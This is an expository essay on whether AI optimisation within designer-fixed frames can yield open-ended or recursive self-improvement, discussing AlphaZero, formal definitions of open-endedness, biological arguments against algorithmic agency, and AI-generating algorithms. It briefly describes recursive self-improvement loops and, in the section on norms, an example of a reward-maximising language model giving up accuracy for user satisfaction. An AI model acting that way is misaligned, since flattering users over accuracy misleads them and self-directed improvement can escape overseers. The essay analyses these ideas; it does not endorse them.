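# Can optimisation within designer-fixed frames produce open-ended self-improvement?

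## What a designer-fixed frame is and what going beyond it would mean

Much of artificial intelligence is optimisation. A program produces candidate solutions, a test scores each one, and the program changes or replaces candidates to raise the score. A candidate can be a plan for a robot arm, a piece of computer code, or a setting of a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values (its parameters). The *frame* is everything the designers fix before a run, including which candidates the program can express, how it changes them, what the test rewards, and how much computation it can use. Researchers disagree about whether a system that optimises inside such a frame can keep improving beyond what its designers anticipated. They disagree partly because they mean different things by "beyond".

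Reinforcement learning is the kind of optimisation discussed most in the debate. An agent (a program that observes a situation and acts in it) receives a numerical reward for what it does and learns a policy, or rule for choosing actions, by trial and error. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the goal as the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. The standard formal description is the Markov decision process, which *Creativity and Markov Decision Processes* (Lahikainen, Ady and Guckelsberger, 2024) defines as four objects: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function. Whoever sets up a simulation supplies all four, and the agent looks for a policy, which is not one of them, so the formal description already includes a frame.

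### The six parts of a frame

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, is a convenient example. It learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by self-play, which means training with versions of itself as opponents or partners. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of each game but no human games to imitate.

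The *search space* is the set of candidate solutions or programs that a system can express and try. For AlphaZero, this is the set of ways of playing that its neural network can represent. The network $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$ takes a board position $s$ and returns a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, and a forecast of the result, $v$. Training changes the parameters $\theta$ but not the number of layers in the network or the size of the board.

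*Topology* means which agents exist in a multi-agent system and which of them can communicate. AlphaZero has about the smallest topology possible, since the latest network plays both sides. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, had a slightly richer topology. The best player so far generated all the training games, and a new player replaced it only after beating it by a set margin.

Then there is the *learning rule*. Before each move AlphaZero simulates many continuations of the game, and this look-ahead yields a revised set of move probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, usually better than the network's first guess. When the game ends with result $z$, the program adjusts $\theta$ by gradient descent, a method that takes small steps in whatever direction most reduces an error. The error is

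$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\|\theta\|^2.$$

The first term grows when the network predicts the result badly. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those produced by the look-ahead, and the third keeps the parameters from growing large. Silver and colleagues chose this formula before training, and it does not change during training.

The *tasks* are chess, shogi and Go, and the team trained a separate copy for each. The *evaluator* is the test, reward or judge that determines which candidates count as better. Here it is the rules of the game, which assign −1 to a loss, 0 to a draw and +1 to a win. The *resources* are 700,000 training steps, 5,000 specialised processors to generate games and 64 newer ones to train the networks.

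*Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) defines the frame more narrowly, as a system's conceptual vocabulary, the solutions it can search and the criteria of success. But topology, learning rule and resources can each stop improvement too, and a flattening performance curve alone does not show which part of the frame caused it.

### Four senses of "beyond"

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match, the fully trained version won 28 games and drew the rest. During training it discovered each of the twelve most popular human openings, though nobody had programmed any of them. This is going beyond the frame in the sense of *results the designers did not foresee*. The designers knew the program would search for winning play but not what that play would look like. The rediscovered openings are a mild case, and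 AlphaGo, an earlier Go program from the same company, is a stronger one because it won with moves that human professionals would very rarely have chosen.

A system would go beyond its frame in a different sense if it had a *growing range of tasks*, meaning that it came to handle kinds of problem that nobody had set it. AlphaZero does not do this. The same algorithm mastered three games, but the team applied it to each one, and the copy trained on chess will never start learning shogi on its own.

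A system might also *change its own learning machinery*. Meta-learning, or learning how to learn, aims at this by having an outer process adjust the rule by which an inner process learns. AlphaGo Zero, a relative of AlphaZero, used something similar but more modest. An automatic procedure tuned a setting of its look-ahead search, which supplies the targets its network learns from. But people chose which setting to tune, and for AlphaZero they reused nearly all the settings across the three games.

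Self-improvement is a change a system makes to itself that raises its later performance. It is recursive when it also makes the system better at improving itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines. It credits the sharper definition to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who required that the system's capacity to improve grow, not only its performance on tasks. The system need not be a single program editing its own source code. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), AI agents, human researchers and automated tests can together form such a loop, provided that the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for the next. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also treats the "self" as purely structural.

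AlphaZero is hard to classify as recursive or not. Its gains feed later gains, because a stronger network makes the look-ahead stronger, and a stronger look-ahead produces better targets for the network. But the procedure that turns games into updates stays the same. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) distinguishes local improvement, which revises behaviour within one episode and keeps nothing, from persistent adaptation, which carries updates forward. AlphaZero's look-ahead during a single game fits the first description, and its training fits the second. The paper reserves "recursive development" for systems that modify the procedures by which they generate, evaluate or admit future updates, and AlphaZero never does that.

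Finally, a system might make *changes to its evaluator*. Training greatly changes how AlphaZero values positions, but it does so by correcting the forecast $v$ against the game's result, which is always scored the same way. A change of evaluator would mean something like scoring elegant losses above dull draws. Cao and Yang think open-ended systems will need evaluators that develop alongside the new primitives (basic concepts or operations) those systems invent. Even a system allowed to rewrite all its code may not be able to change its evaluator so freely. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, may alter any part of its own code, including its measure of success, once it has proved the alteration useful. But as Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026) point out in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, it may adopt a new measure only if the new one is provably better according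 to the old one.

Someone who says AlphaZero outgrew its makers and someone who says it never left the frame they gave it are both right, because the first is talking about unforeseen results and the second about the learning machinery and the evaluator. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) identifies the same confusion in the research literature and proposes sorting systems by what they improve (their behaviour, their trained policy, their evaluator or the research process itself) and by how far people remain involved.

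The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished exploratory creativity, which searches a space of ideas, from transformational creativity, which changes the rules that define the space. As Lahikainen and colleagues recount, Geraint Wiggins later formalised the transformational kind as ordinary search one level up, through a space in which every point is itself a set of rules. This makes rule-changing look like something a program could do, but somebody has to supply the space of rule sets, so the question of the frame arises again at that level. *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* (2021) treats the distinction as one of degree, since a search may be kept out of a region by a hard constraint or only by a bias in how it moves. AlphaZero has both kinds of limit. It cannot play on a larger board, and there may be ways of playing that its network could represent but its training never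 reaches.

Whether a novelty goes beyond the frame also depends on the level at which the system is described. Taylor's *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (2018) classifies evolutionary novelties by whether and how an observer's model of the system would have to change to accommodate them. A simulated creature with longer legs fits the existing model. Taylor calls a novelty transformational if it requires a concept the model lacked, as the first flying creature in a world of walkers might. He says explicitly that the label is relative to a given model, so a modeller who had already thought of flight would classify the same creature differently.

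### A definition of open-endedness

Unending production of this sort is called open-endedness. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) gives the definition most used in recent machine learning. In it, a system produces a sequence of artifacts $X_1, X_2, \ldots$, such as designs, theorems or successive versions of a game-playing policy. An observer who has seen the artifacts up to time $t$ uses a statistical model $\hat{X}_t$ to predict any later artifact $X_T$, and a loss $\ell(t,T)$ measures the prediction's error. The system is open-ended for that observer if the sequence is both novel and learnable.

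Novelty is the condition

$$\forall t,\ \forall T > t,\ \exists T' > T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

Freeze what the observer knows at any moment $t$ and pick any future artifact. There is always a still later one that the frozen observer would predict even worse. (The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over whatever is random in the system.)

Learnability is the condition

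$$\forall T,\ \forall t < T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t < t' < T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

Here the artifact is fixed while the observer's knowledge grows, and seeing more of the history must improve the observer's prediction. Hughes and colleagues illustrate both conditions with a research student who follows another laboratory's papers. Given what she knows today, for any one paper there is always a later one that would surprise her more, and reading the earlier papers always helps her predict the next.

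Novelty and learnability each rule out something the other allows. Suppose a television shows random static, and a remote control keeps switching it to a new and arbitrary pattern of noise. Every switch can surprise the viewer, but learnability fails because past channels carry no information about the next one, so a longer history does not help. (If the television stays on one channel, novelty fails instead. The viewer soon learns the statistics of the noise, and averaging removes the surprise of individual flickers.) Novelty also fails for a program that prints the solutions of a small puzzle over and over in the same order. More history helps for as long as there is anything left to learn, but the number of solutions is finite. If the observer makes one forecast at time $t$ for everything to come, only finitely many losses are possible, so once the program has printed the solution with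 the largest loss, no later loss can exceed it.

That argument also applies beyond puzzles. A finite memory can hold only finitely many different networks, so AlphaZero would eventually run out of new ones too. Hughes and colleagues deal with this by giving the observer a time horizon. Their example is AdA, an agent trained on a pool of 25 billion task variants in a simulated three-dimensional world. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training because the task space and network size were limited, so they call it finitely open-ended with a horizon of about one month. Taylor similarly allows that a finite space can be so large that evolution would not visit all its worthwhile points within the lifetime of the universe. People disagree about whether a system with such a distant limit should count as open-ended.

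There is a gap in the definition all the same. A chess program that kept finding ever stranger and more intricate ways to lose could satisfy both conditions. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, press this objection: novelty and learnability do not show that an agent is getting better at anything. They propose to measure how much an agent must find out in order to reach a given level of reward $\rho$:

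$$B_\rho = \inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar{r}_\theta(A)] \ge \rho} I(\theta; A).$$

In this formula $\theta$ stands for the unknown facts about the environment (and no longer for network parameters), $\bar{r}_\theta(A)$ is the average reward of action $A$, and $I(\theta;A)$ is the information about those facts that the choice of action reflects. An environment is open-ended if some agent can make this quantity, averaged over its run, grow in proportion to time. No environment with a finite set of actions qualifies, because the choice can reflect only a limited amount of information, at most about 20 bits for a million actions. An infinite set isn't always enough either. If the payoffs are independent draws from one distribution, the quantity grows no faster than the logarithm of time. Zhu and Van Roy construct an environment that meets the definition. It is roughly an endless row of switches, each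 with its own unknown payoff, of which the agent may turn on any finite number, and there is always another switch worth finding. Its rules never change. On this definition, a fixed frame can leave endless room for improvement if the search space is infinite and has the right structure. However, this toy environment is little evidence of how much room any real system has.

*TerraLingua* (2026) offers some evidence that novelty alone is a poor guide. It simulates a world in which language-model agents leave texts for one another. Two variants of this world with relatively high rates of novelty scored 0.63 and 0.60 on a combined measure of the texts' complexity, while the best variant scored 0.73. The new texts in those two variants were mostly noise, and later texts did not build on them.

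### What follows from having an observer

Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer, the period of watching and the loss function, which specifies what the observer cares about predicting. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse may find each design new but learn nothing from any of them. A student of aerospace engineering is surprised by the designs and learns from them. An alien with vast knowledge of the subject finds none of them new. The system is open-ended only for the student.

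Once the observer is given, experiments can still test whether a system is open-ended, for instance by measuring how well people predict its next output. Hughes and colleagues also require the observer to fix the loss in advance and without knowledge of the system. Otherwise, an observer could ignore the system's artifacts and judge their own daydreams to be open-ended.

Under this definition, a system can stop being open-ended for people by getting too far ahead of them. An expert may keep learning from AlphaZero's successive versions after an average club player can no longer follow them, while an oracle that already knew perfect play would never have learned anything from them. A system can also meet the definition without exploring its domain thoroughly. Other researchers found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero at Go and are simple enough for amateurs to learn.

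Both conditions apply only to the artifacts, not to the system that produced them. Hughes and colleagues can therefore count AlphaGo as open-ended, if narrow, even though its learning rule and evaluator stayed fixed. *A Matter of Time* (2026) is stricter. It reserves "strong open-endedness" for systems that alter the effective rules by which they reach future states, so surprising games of Go would not be enough, however many a system produced.

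There are three main answers to whether optimisation inside a frame can keep improving indefinitely. The first is that no algorithm can leave its frame, because its rules define from the outset every possibility it can reach, whereas living things keep finding uses for objects that nobody could have listed beforehand. The second is that a fixed frame can be wide enough for a system to keep surprising and teaching its observers. Hughes and colleagues lean towards this view and add that any superhuman AI would have to be open-ended. The third is that the problem lies in fixed objectives, because the stepping stones to a great discovery seldom resemble it. On this view, a search that collects whatever is new and interesting can get further than one that rewards only visible progress towards a goal.

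## The view that no algorithm can leave its frame

The most sweeping of these answers comes from theoretical biology. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* that an algorithm can do only what its starting definitions contain, at least implicitly. They define an algorithm as any process that could run on a universal Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. This includes neural networks and programs that rewrite themselves, so if the argument is right, neither widening the frame nor letting a system change its own learning machinery would help.

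The argument is about affordances, the uses or opportunities that an object offers to a particular agent. It has four steps:

1. Nobody can list in advance all the uses of an object.
2. An algorithm can handle only what its starting definitions contain, so it cannot handle uses in general.
3. Organisms do find and exploit new affordances, so they can do something that no algorithm can.
4. Evolution is open-ended only if organisms keep exploiting new affordances. Open-ended evolution therefore requires organisms that are agents, and no computer simulation will produce it.

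### An engine block and a coconut

Roli and colleagues' main example uses an engine block. Its makers meant it to drive a car, but it can also serve as a tractor chassis or a paperweight, its cylinder bores can hold wine bottles, and its corners can crack coconuts. They call this collection of uses indefinite, meaning that nobody can know its extent beforehand, whether or not it is infinite. They add that no use can be deduced from another. For example, someone who knew everything about the block as a paperweight would know its weight but might know nothing about its corners.

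A planning program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. It can work out how to crack the coconut on the block if it has three facts: the block has hard, sharp corners; hitting a breakable thing against such a corner breaks it; and coconuts are breakable. Without them, it can't. Statistical learning does not help, according to Roli and colleagues, because a program that keeps refining its estimate of what makes a good paperweight will never arrive at cracking coconuts. If the designers do supply the three facts, the premises already imply the use, so the program has discovered nothing.

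They compare a program's possibilities to LEGO bricks. The number of constructions is huge, and unlimited if more bricks keep arriving, but each combines known parts in known ways. With sticky tape and a cutter, neither the parts nor the ways of joining them are fixed.

Kauffman calls whatever lies one step beyond the present state of things the *adjacent possible*. Each step into it changes what the next step can be. Once someone has opened a coconut on the block, for instance, the half-shells could serve as bowls. On this view, an organism's goals, actions and affordances keep generating one another, and evolution has no fixed space of possibilities to search. But a changing adjacent possible does not by itself show that there is no fixed space. The available moves in chess also change with every move, although the rules fix the complete set of positions before the game begins. The living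 world differs from chess here only if it has no such complete set, and the only support for that claim is the first step of the argument.

### Unlistable uses and uncomputable ones

The inference from step 1 to step 2 fails as it stands. A program of a few lines can print every string of one character, then every string of two characters, and so on for ever. Nobody could write out its whole output in advance. Yet any use of an engine block that a person can describe in a sentence will turn up there after a finite time, including uses that nobody has thought of yet. So the fact that people can't list something beforehand is no obstacle to an algorithm. (This is a hopeless way to look for uses in practice. With 26 letters and a space there are about $10^{143}$ strings of 100 characters, and hardly any of them mean anything.)

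What the little program lacks is a way to tell good suggestions from gibberish. The argument therefore has to be about recognising uses, and it needs a premise something like this:

*Some organisms pick out useful new actions by a process that no program could reproduce, even a program with the same senses, the same past experience, a source of chance and the same freedom to experiment.*

This premise is at least coherent, since there are mathematical tasks that no program can perform. For example, no program can list all and only the programs that run for ever. A proof that crows or people reliably do something equivalent would establish the premise. Roli and colleagues assert that some behaviours of organisms are not computable, but they base this largely on the claim that the uses of an object cannot be listed, which is too weak to support it. Observation alone can't show that a behaviour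 is not computable either, because a program could store and replay any finite record of behaviour, however inventive.

They also appeal to Robert Rosen, a theoretical biologist who drew an abstract diagram of a living system's organisation and proved that this kind of organisation "has no largest model". They take this to mean that any formal model of an organism leaves out some of its behaviours. A model extended to include those behaviours leaves out others, much as Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent formal theory of arithmetic always leaves some true statements unproved.

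I doubt that this gets them what they need... 

since, by their own account, every single behaviour fits into some extended model. A program could work through the extensions one after another, and no behaviour would be permanently out of its reach. It would again lack only a way to tell which extension the occasion calls for. The status of Rosen's result is also less settled than the comparison with Gödel suggests. Roli and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have modelled his diagram in a recursive programming language. In a podcast interview of July 2026, Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), Jaeger said that the diagram did not fit a real cell and had mathematical complications, though he credits the biochemist Jannie Hofmeyr with a corrected version that keeps its main properties.

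Even if formal models of organisms are incomplete, that may not distinguish organisms from machines. The biologist Michael Levin argues in *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)* that formal models do not fully describe computers and materials either.

### Finding means and choosing ends

Roli and colleagues apply the argument to robots too, although a robot seems better placed than a planning program because it meets a physical world that nobody has formalised. They imagine a robot that has to open coconuts with only the engine block. By moving at random, it may find out that the block is hard and sharp, but it cannot tell that this matters and that "move to the left" does not. Opening the nut may take several coordinated discoveries, none of which follows from the others. No score rises as the robot gets closer, so its success would be "blind luck over some unknown time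 scale".

This fairly describes a hard search problem, but a slow search can still succeed, and evolution also works by variation without foresight. A crow facing the same nut is no better able than the robot to know in advance that sharpness will matter. Roli and colleagues say that organisms overcome this difficulty by *semiosis*, the making of meaning, and that algorithms can't do this because nothing matters to them. A creature that must keep itself alive has needs, which make some features of the world relevant to it.

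That would explain why a crow wants the coconut open, but not how it discovers that the corner of an engine block can crack it. A bacterium also has needs, yet it will never discover this. The robot already has the only criterion its task requires, an open coconut, even though someone else chose it. Finding new means to a given end is a different ability from choosing new ends. The first concerns the frame's search space and the second its evaluator. Agents in simulated games have pursued goals set by their designers by using objects in ways the designers had not planned. So the argument that algorithms cannot leave their frame looks stronger for choosing ends than for finding means.

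Roli and colleagues also argue that an algorithm's inputs entirely determine its outputs, so it does not act from its own internal organisation. But a trained network's response depends on parameters that its whole training history has shaped. If that history counts as input, it is hard to see why an animal's history should not.

### Self-made goals

*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) gives the fullest version of the argument about ends. A living cell makes its own parts. Its metabolism produces proteins and fats, which fold and assemble inside a carefully regulated interior, and some of them form the membranes and transporters that keep the interior regulated. This self-manufacture is called *autopoiesis*. Because the cell must keep working to exist, it has a goal that nobody gave it, which is to stay alive. A person can store, erase and reload an algorithm without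 affecting its performance, and its goals always come from outside, even when it selects among several. Jaeger therefore proposes renaming artificial intelligence "algorithmic mimicry".

Jaeger concedes that software can emulate self-production, and cites John von Neumann's work on self-reproducing automata as an early case. But software does not build the hardware it runs on. In a cell, the enzymes that read the genome are themselves produced by reading it, and Jaeger thinks no simulation on a conventional computer reproduces this intertwining of code and matter.

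The claim is now about present computer architecture. Jaeger calls artificial general intelligence "extremely unlikely" in the current framework, whereas the 2022 paper calls it impossible. He expects that if it ever arrives, it will come from a biological laboratory. By 2026 he was saying that people probably will build sentient machines at some point, but that these would be living systems and no longer "real machines". The problem is that no success could then count against the thesis, because a machine that set its own goals would no longer be considered a machine.

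### Small worlds and the regress of search spaces

Jaeger also argues that algorithms exist in *small worlds* and organisms in *large worlds*, a distinction taken from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small world, every problem is well defined, with a starting state, a target state and a search space of steps that might connect them. Chess is a small world despite its enormous number of positions, because the legal moves in each position are clear. In a large world, information is scarce, ambiguous or misleading, and an organism has to work out what its problem is before it can solve it.

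Jaeger argues that a program cannot carve a small world out of a large one for itself, because any attempt starts a regress. To draw the boundary of a search space, the program must decide which features of the situation are relevant. That decision is itself an optimisation problem, so it requires its own search space, and the program must again decide what is relevant to draw that boundary. He told Brain Inspired that programs that rewrite their own rules do not escape this problem, because at some point the rewriting follows fixed rules.

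No system, including an organism, can choose all of its criteria by search, because search already presupposes a criterion. Jaeger's example of a creature that avoids the regress is a bacterium, which distinguishes nutrients from toxins using mechanisms that evolution gave it. It therefore begins with something it did not search for, as does a program with a built-in test. In the 2026 interview, Jaeger describes innate behaviour as a store of evolutionary trial and error and says that evolution supplies a starting set of parameters, which sounds much like a frame.

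He would answer that the bacterium's starting point is its own because it comes from a history of organisms keeping themselves alive, whereas an engineer supplied the program's. The origins do differ, but nothing in the regress makes that difference important. A chemical sensor that distinguishes sugar from poison does so equally well whether natural selection or an engineer produced it.

Designers can also fix a format for raw input, such as the pixels of a camera image, and a general learning rule, instead of specifying each relevant feature. The camera will then record scenes that nobody foresaw. A general-purpose programming language can express every algorithm, so a program that writes programs need not start from a narrow space either. Roli and colleagues count all this as predefined, because the designers still choose the data, the method and the function to maximise. In *How you think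 about minds influences how you view the world*, an interview with Matthew Sheffield, Jaeger similarly argues that the meaning in language models' answers comes from the people who curate the data, set the targets and write the prompts.

But if the frame of a neural network includes everything the network could come to represent, then the frame of a brain, by the same standard, includes everything its neurons could come to represent. The biologists reject the comparison. In *The Cyborg Myth*, an essay based on a talk of February 2026, Jaeger argues that nobody can list all the functions of a neuron in advance, because they depend on the cell's history and surroundings and keep changing. This applies to cells the same premise as the engine-block example, and it still doesn't follow that what can't be listed can't be computed.

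### Norms and maximisation

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (Sarma, 2026) makes an argument about norms that concerns the evaluator more directly. A norm, in Sarma's sense, is a standard such as "do not assert without sufficient evidence", which applies even in situations that no explicit rule covers. A system that responded to norms could refuse to do what its evaluator rewards. Sarma argues that a system built on optimisation can never refuse in this way, including language models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which learn to produce text that people are predicted to prefer.

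Sarma sets two conditions for responding to norms. The first, *incommensurability*, is that the system treats some boundaries as absolute, so that no amount of other benefit can justify crossing them. The second, *apophatic responsiveness*, is the capacity to stop, without further calculation, when such a boundary is under threat. A monitor that uses reasoning to check whether the system's reasoning has gone wrong relies on the capacity in doubt, so it would need a second monitor, which would need a third, and so on. Only a direct interrupt ends the series. Sarma compares this interrupt to a watchdog timer, a device that resets a computer when its software hangs.

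Training from human feedback combines accuracy, politeness, safety and everything else into a single number, and Sarma concludes that it violates both conditions. If accuracy adds 100 points to the reward, the system will give it up for 101 points' worth of user satisfaction. Some output always scores highest, so the system proceeds to that output and never stops on the grounds that continuing would be wrong.

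The trade in this example depends on adding the two values together, but an optimiser can also maximise over a restricted set of options. AlphaZero gives illegal moves a probability of zero, so it never plays one, even if doing so would help it win. Sarma classes such constraints as external management, arguing that a finite list of prohibitions never amounts to a norm. That may be right, but then the obstacle is specifying the boundary rather than maximisation.

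The claim that maximisation determines everything such a system does has a more serious problem. Gradient descent adjusts the model's parameters during training. When people later use the model, it computes probabilities from those parameters and usually samples from them, without searching for the answer that would earn the most reward. Sarma uses the same distinction to exempt human beings. Natural selection optimised our ancestors for reproduction, but the mechanisms it left us with do not aim at reproduction at every moment. It is unclear why this exemption should not also cover a trained network.

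Even if the argument succeeds, it applies only to pure maximisers, not to algorithms in general, since a watchdog timer is itself a computable mechanism. Sarma says that a true agent would need its interrupt to be integrated rather than imposed from outside, and leaves open whether engineers could build such a system.

### Whether a program could simulate an organism

The most direct reply to this position is that organisms may be computable. Suppose physical law and chance govern everything a crow does, and a computer with a source of randomness could approximate the relevant physics to any desired accuracy. Then a sufficiently detailed simulation of the crow and its surroundings would improvise tools as well as the crow does, and step 3 would be false. No one could run such a simulation today, but the biologists' claim is about what algorithms can do in principle.

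Jaeger answers that this confuses a model with the thing modelled. Alan Turing's theory describes what a person can calculate by mechanically following fixed rules, and it was never a theory of physics. Jaeger regards it as trivially true that people can simulate physical processes, but says it does not follow that those processes are computations. On his view, a simulation of agency is therefore not agency.

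He is right that nobody has proved all of physics computable, so the reply from simulation also rests on an unproved assumption. But the distinction between agency and its simulation does not determine what a program can achieve within a frame. Although a simulated storm makes nothing wet, a simulated chess player wins real games, and a better pump designed by a simulated engineer would be as useful as one designed by a living engineer. To show that a program's achievements must run out, Jaeger and his colleagues need to show that it would behave differently from a real agent, and that depends on the unproved premise about uncomputable recognition.

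Roli and colleagues themselves raise the objection that an observer may have no way to distinguish real agency from a sophisticated algorithm that imitates it. They call this "quite serious" and reply that their account explains more about living things, such as how they maintain and repair themselves. That may be a good reason to prefer the account as biology, but it does not restore a limit on an algorithm's performance, because a truly indistinguishable imitation would find new affordances as often as a real agent.

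### Open-ended evolution without agents

Step 4 applies the argument to artificial life, the attempt to build lifelike processes in software. In simulations such as Tierra and Avida, small programs copy themselves with errors and compete for resources. Some have evolved into parasites that live off others. Roli and colleagues respond that an Avida organism can exploit a "new" nutrient only because the programmers had already defined that nutrient as food. They also point out that such simulations have tended to get stuck at a certain level of complexity, and suggest that a lack of agency explains this. But a population that is too small, an environment that is too simple or a run that is too short could also produce the same result.

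Jaeger's account of life's origin raises a problem for this step. He told the Brain Inspired podcast that natural selection presupposes agency, so the first agents cannot have evolved by natural selection and must have arisen through some kind of chemical self-organisation. If so, matter without agency produced agents, one of the greatest novelties in the history of life. One could answer that chemistry can do this because it is not an algorithm, but that answer makes uncomputable physics, rather than agency, the reason simulations fall short.

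### What would count against the view

Defenders of this view can say that any result was implicitly in the program's frame, because whatever a program has done must have been possible for it. If a chess program makes a move that astonishes everyone, they reply that its rules determined the move and the audience merely could not follow the calculation. If a simulated creature invents a tool, they reply that the simulator already contained the relevant properties. If a network forms a category nobody taught it, they reply that it drew on regularities in data that people had selected.

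This would not trouble Jaeger much, since he says his case is not empirical but rests on the design of algorithmic systems. He also dismisses the demand for a single decisive experiment as "empirical fundamentalism". Sarma's position is only slightly more vulnerable, because it allows that outside observation can show that a system lacks the capacity to respond to norms, but never that a system has that capacity.

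In *The Cyborg Myth*, Jaeger discusses the thought experiment of replacing a person's neurons one at a time with artificial devices, and he invites anyone who disagrees with him to carry it out. If the devices were ordinary computers and the person went on improvising, choosing goals and reporting the same experiences, that would clearly weaken his view, because it would be hard to maintain that those abilities depend on living cells. He acknowledges that nobody will be able to try this for a long time.

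A more practical test would adapt the coconut example. Before the trial, defenders of the view would list the properties, actions and rules they regard as implicit in a particular robot's program. The robot would then attempt a task in an unfamiliar workshop, where success would require several unrelated discoveries. If it succeeded far more often than random movement would, using properties outside the list, that would count against the claim that robots can find new uses only by luck. It would not test the claim that robots cannot choose their own ends. If the defenders declined to fix the list in advance, "no algorithm can leave its frame" would be true by definition and would not limit how much a frame can contain.

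## The view that a fixed frame can be wide enough

People who think a fixed frame can be wide enough argue that a short list of definitions can imply an enormous amount. They may grant that whatever a program does was implicit in its starting definitions, but they deny that this is much of a limit. They draw on the theory of computation, the history of life, a proposal for algorithms that would design AI by themselves, and a hypothesis about what a single reward can produce.

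### Fixed machines and fixed laws

A *universal machine* is a computer whose own rules never change but which can run any program. Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, give the standard definition. Apart from a detail about how the input is encoded, it requires that for every computing machine $T$ there is a string of symbols $\langle T \rangle$ that makes the universal machine $U$ behave like $T$:

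$$U(\langle T \rangle\, x) = T(x) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

A chess program and a weather model differ only in the string, and $U$ is the same for both. A laptop is universal in this sense, except that its memory is limited.

So designers can fix the machine without excluding any algorithm, as long as the system searches over programs, which AlphaZero does not. A fixed learning rule need not exclude other learning rules either. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, points out that a recurrent neural network, which feeds its own activity back into itself, is also universal in principle, so it can encode any learning algorithm, including one that works quite differently from the algorithm that trained it.

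Universality shows only that the programs exist. Clune cites biology as evidence that a blind process can find remarkable things under fixed rules. He calls Darwinian evolution a "remarkably unintelligent algorithm" and an existence proof, since it began with simple replicators and eventually produced the human mind. As far as anyone knows, the laws of physics stayed the same throughout.

Evolution on Earth is good evidence that fixed laws do not rule out open-ended novelty. Whether this carries over to computers depends on whether a program could reproduce the relevant physics, which Jaeger disputes. Evolution on Earth is also a single case, and one we would observe whether intelligence arises on one planet in ten or one in a trillion, because anyone able to ask how it arose must live on a planet where it did. It is therefore weak evidence of how much luck or computation a second success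 would take. Clune concedes that evolution used "unfathomable amounts of computation", but he hopes that researchers can work out which of its features mattered and reproduce them with less computation.

### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

Clune says that most AI researchers look for the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and leave combining them for later. He lists dozens of candidate blocks and doubts that anyone could fit them all together by hand. He proposes instead an *AI-generating algorithm*, which would learn as much of its own design as possible. It would learn the architecture of its networks (their parts and how these connect), the learning algorithm, and the environments in which the networks train.

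Clune argues for this from the history of the field. Programmers spent decades writing detectors for edges and textures so that computers could recognise images. From about 2012, networks that learned the whole task from data outperformed those hand-written detectors. Automatic searches later produced architectures that beat human designs on two standard tests of image recognition. Clune expects the same to happen to the parts of AI systems that people still design by hand. He thinks this route will more likely than not reach general AI before hand design does, though he says he is very uncertain.

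The environments matter most for the question of frames, because Clune agrees that many frames limit what optimisation within them can achieve. Self-play has produced excellent players of Go and the video game Dota, but he says that no amount of it will produce an agent that can drive, write poetry or do science. The players keep changing while their world stays the same. He wants an algorithm that also generates new worlds and the reward that defines success in each.

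This moves the frame up a level, because somebody still has to supply the outer algorithm and decide what the generator of environments should aim for. Clune calls the choice of aim one of the key open questions. Rewarding environments for producing intelligence would require a measure of intelligence. It would also give no guidance at the start, much as nobody could breed bacteria into people by selecting the ones with the highest IQ scores.

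The generator may also run out of new environments. POET, an early system that Clune helped build, changes both the terrain and the agents that cross it. Hughes and colleagues expect it to stop producing anything new once its agents can cross every terrain its settings allow. A generator that wrote its environments as programs would not run out in this way, but it would have to find the few useful programs among a vast number of useless ones.

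### One reward in a rich world

Designers may not need to generate many worlds if one is rich enough. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise an agent's reward in its environment. To minimise its hunger, a squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to bury them, remember the places and mislead thieves. Nobody needs to set perception, planning, memory and social intelligence as separate goals.

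Silver and colleagues also argue that the choice of reward matters little. An agent rewarded with one point for each round pebble it collects might, to maximise its score, have to find beaches, understand the tides, persuade people to help, quarry stone and shape new pebbles, and eventually run a company. The reward stays trivial, and the complexity of these tasks comes from the world. They conjecture that a powerful agent learning by trial and error in such a world would in practice develop general intelligence.

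If they are right, a fixed evaluator does not limit the means a system can discover. It would still determine the system's goal, since the company exists to collect pebbles.

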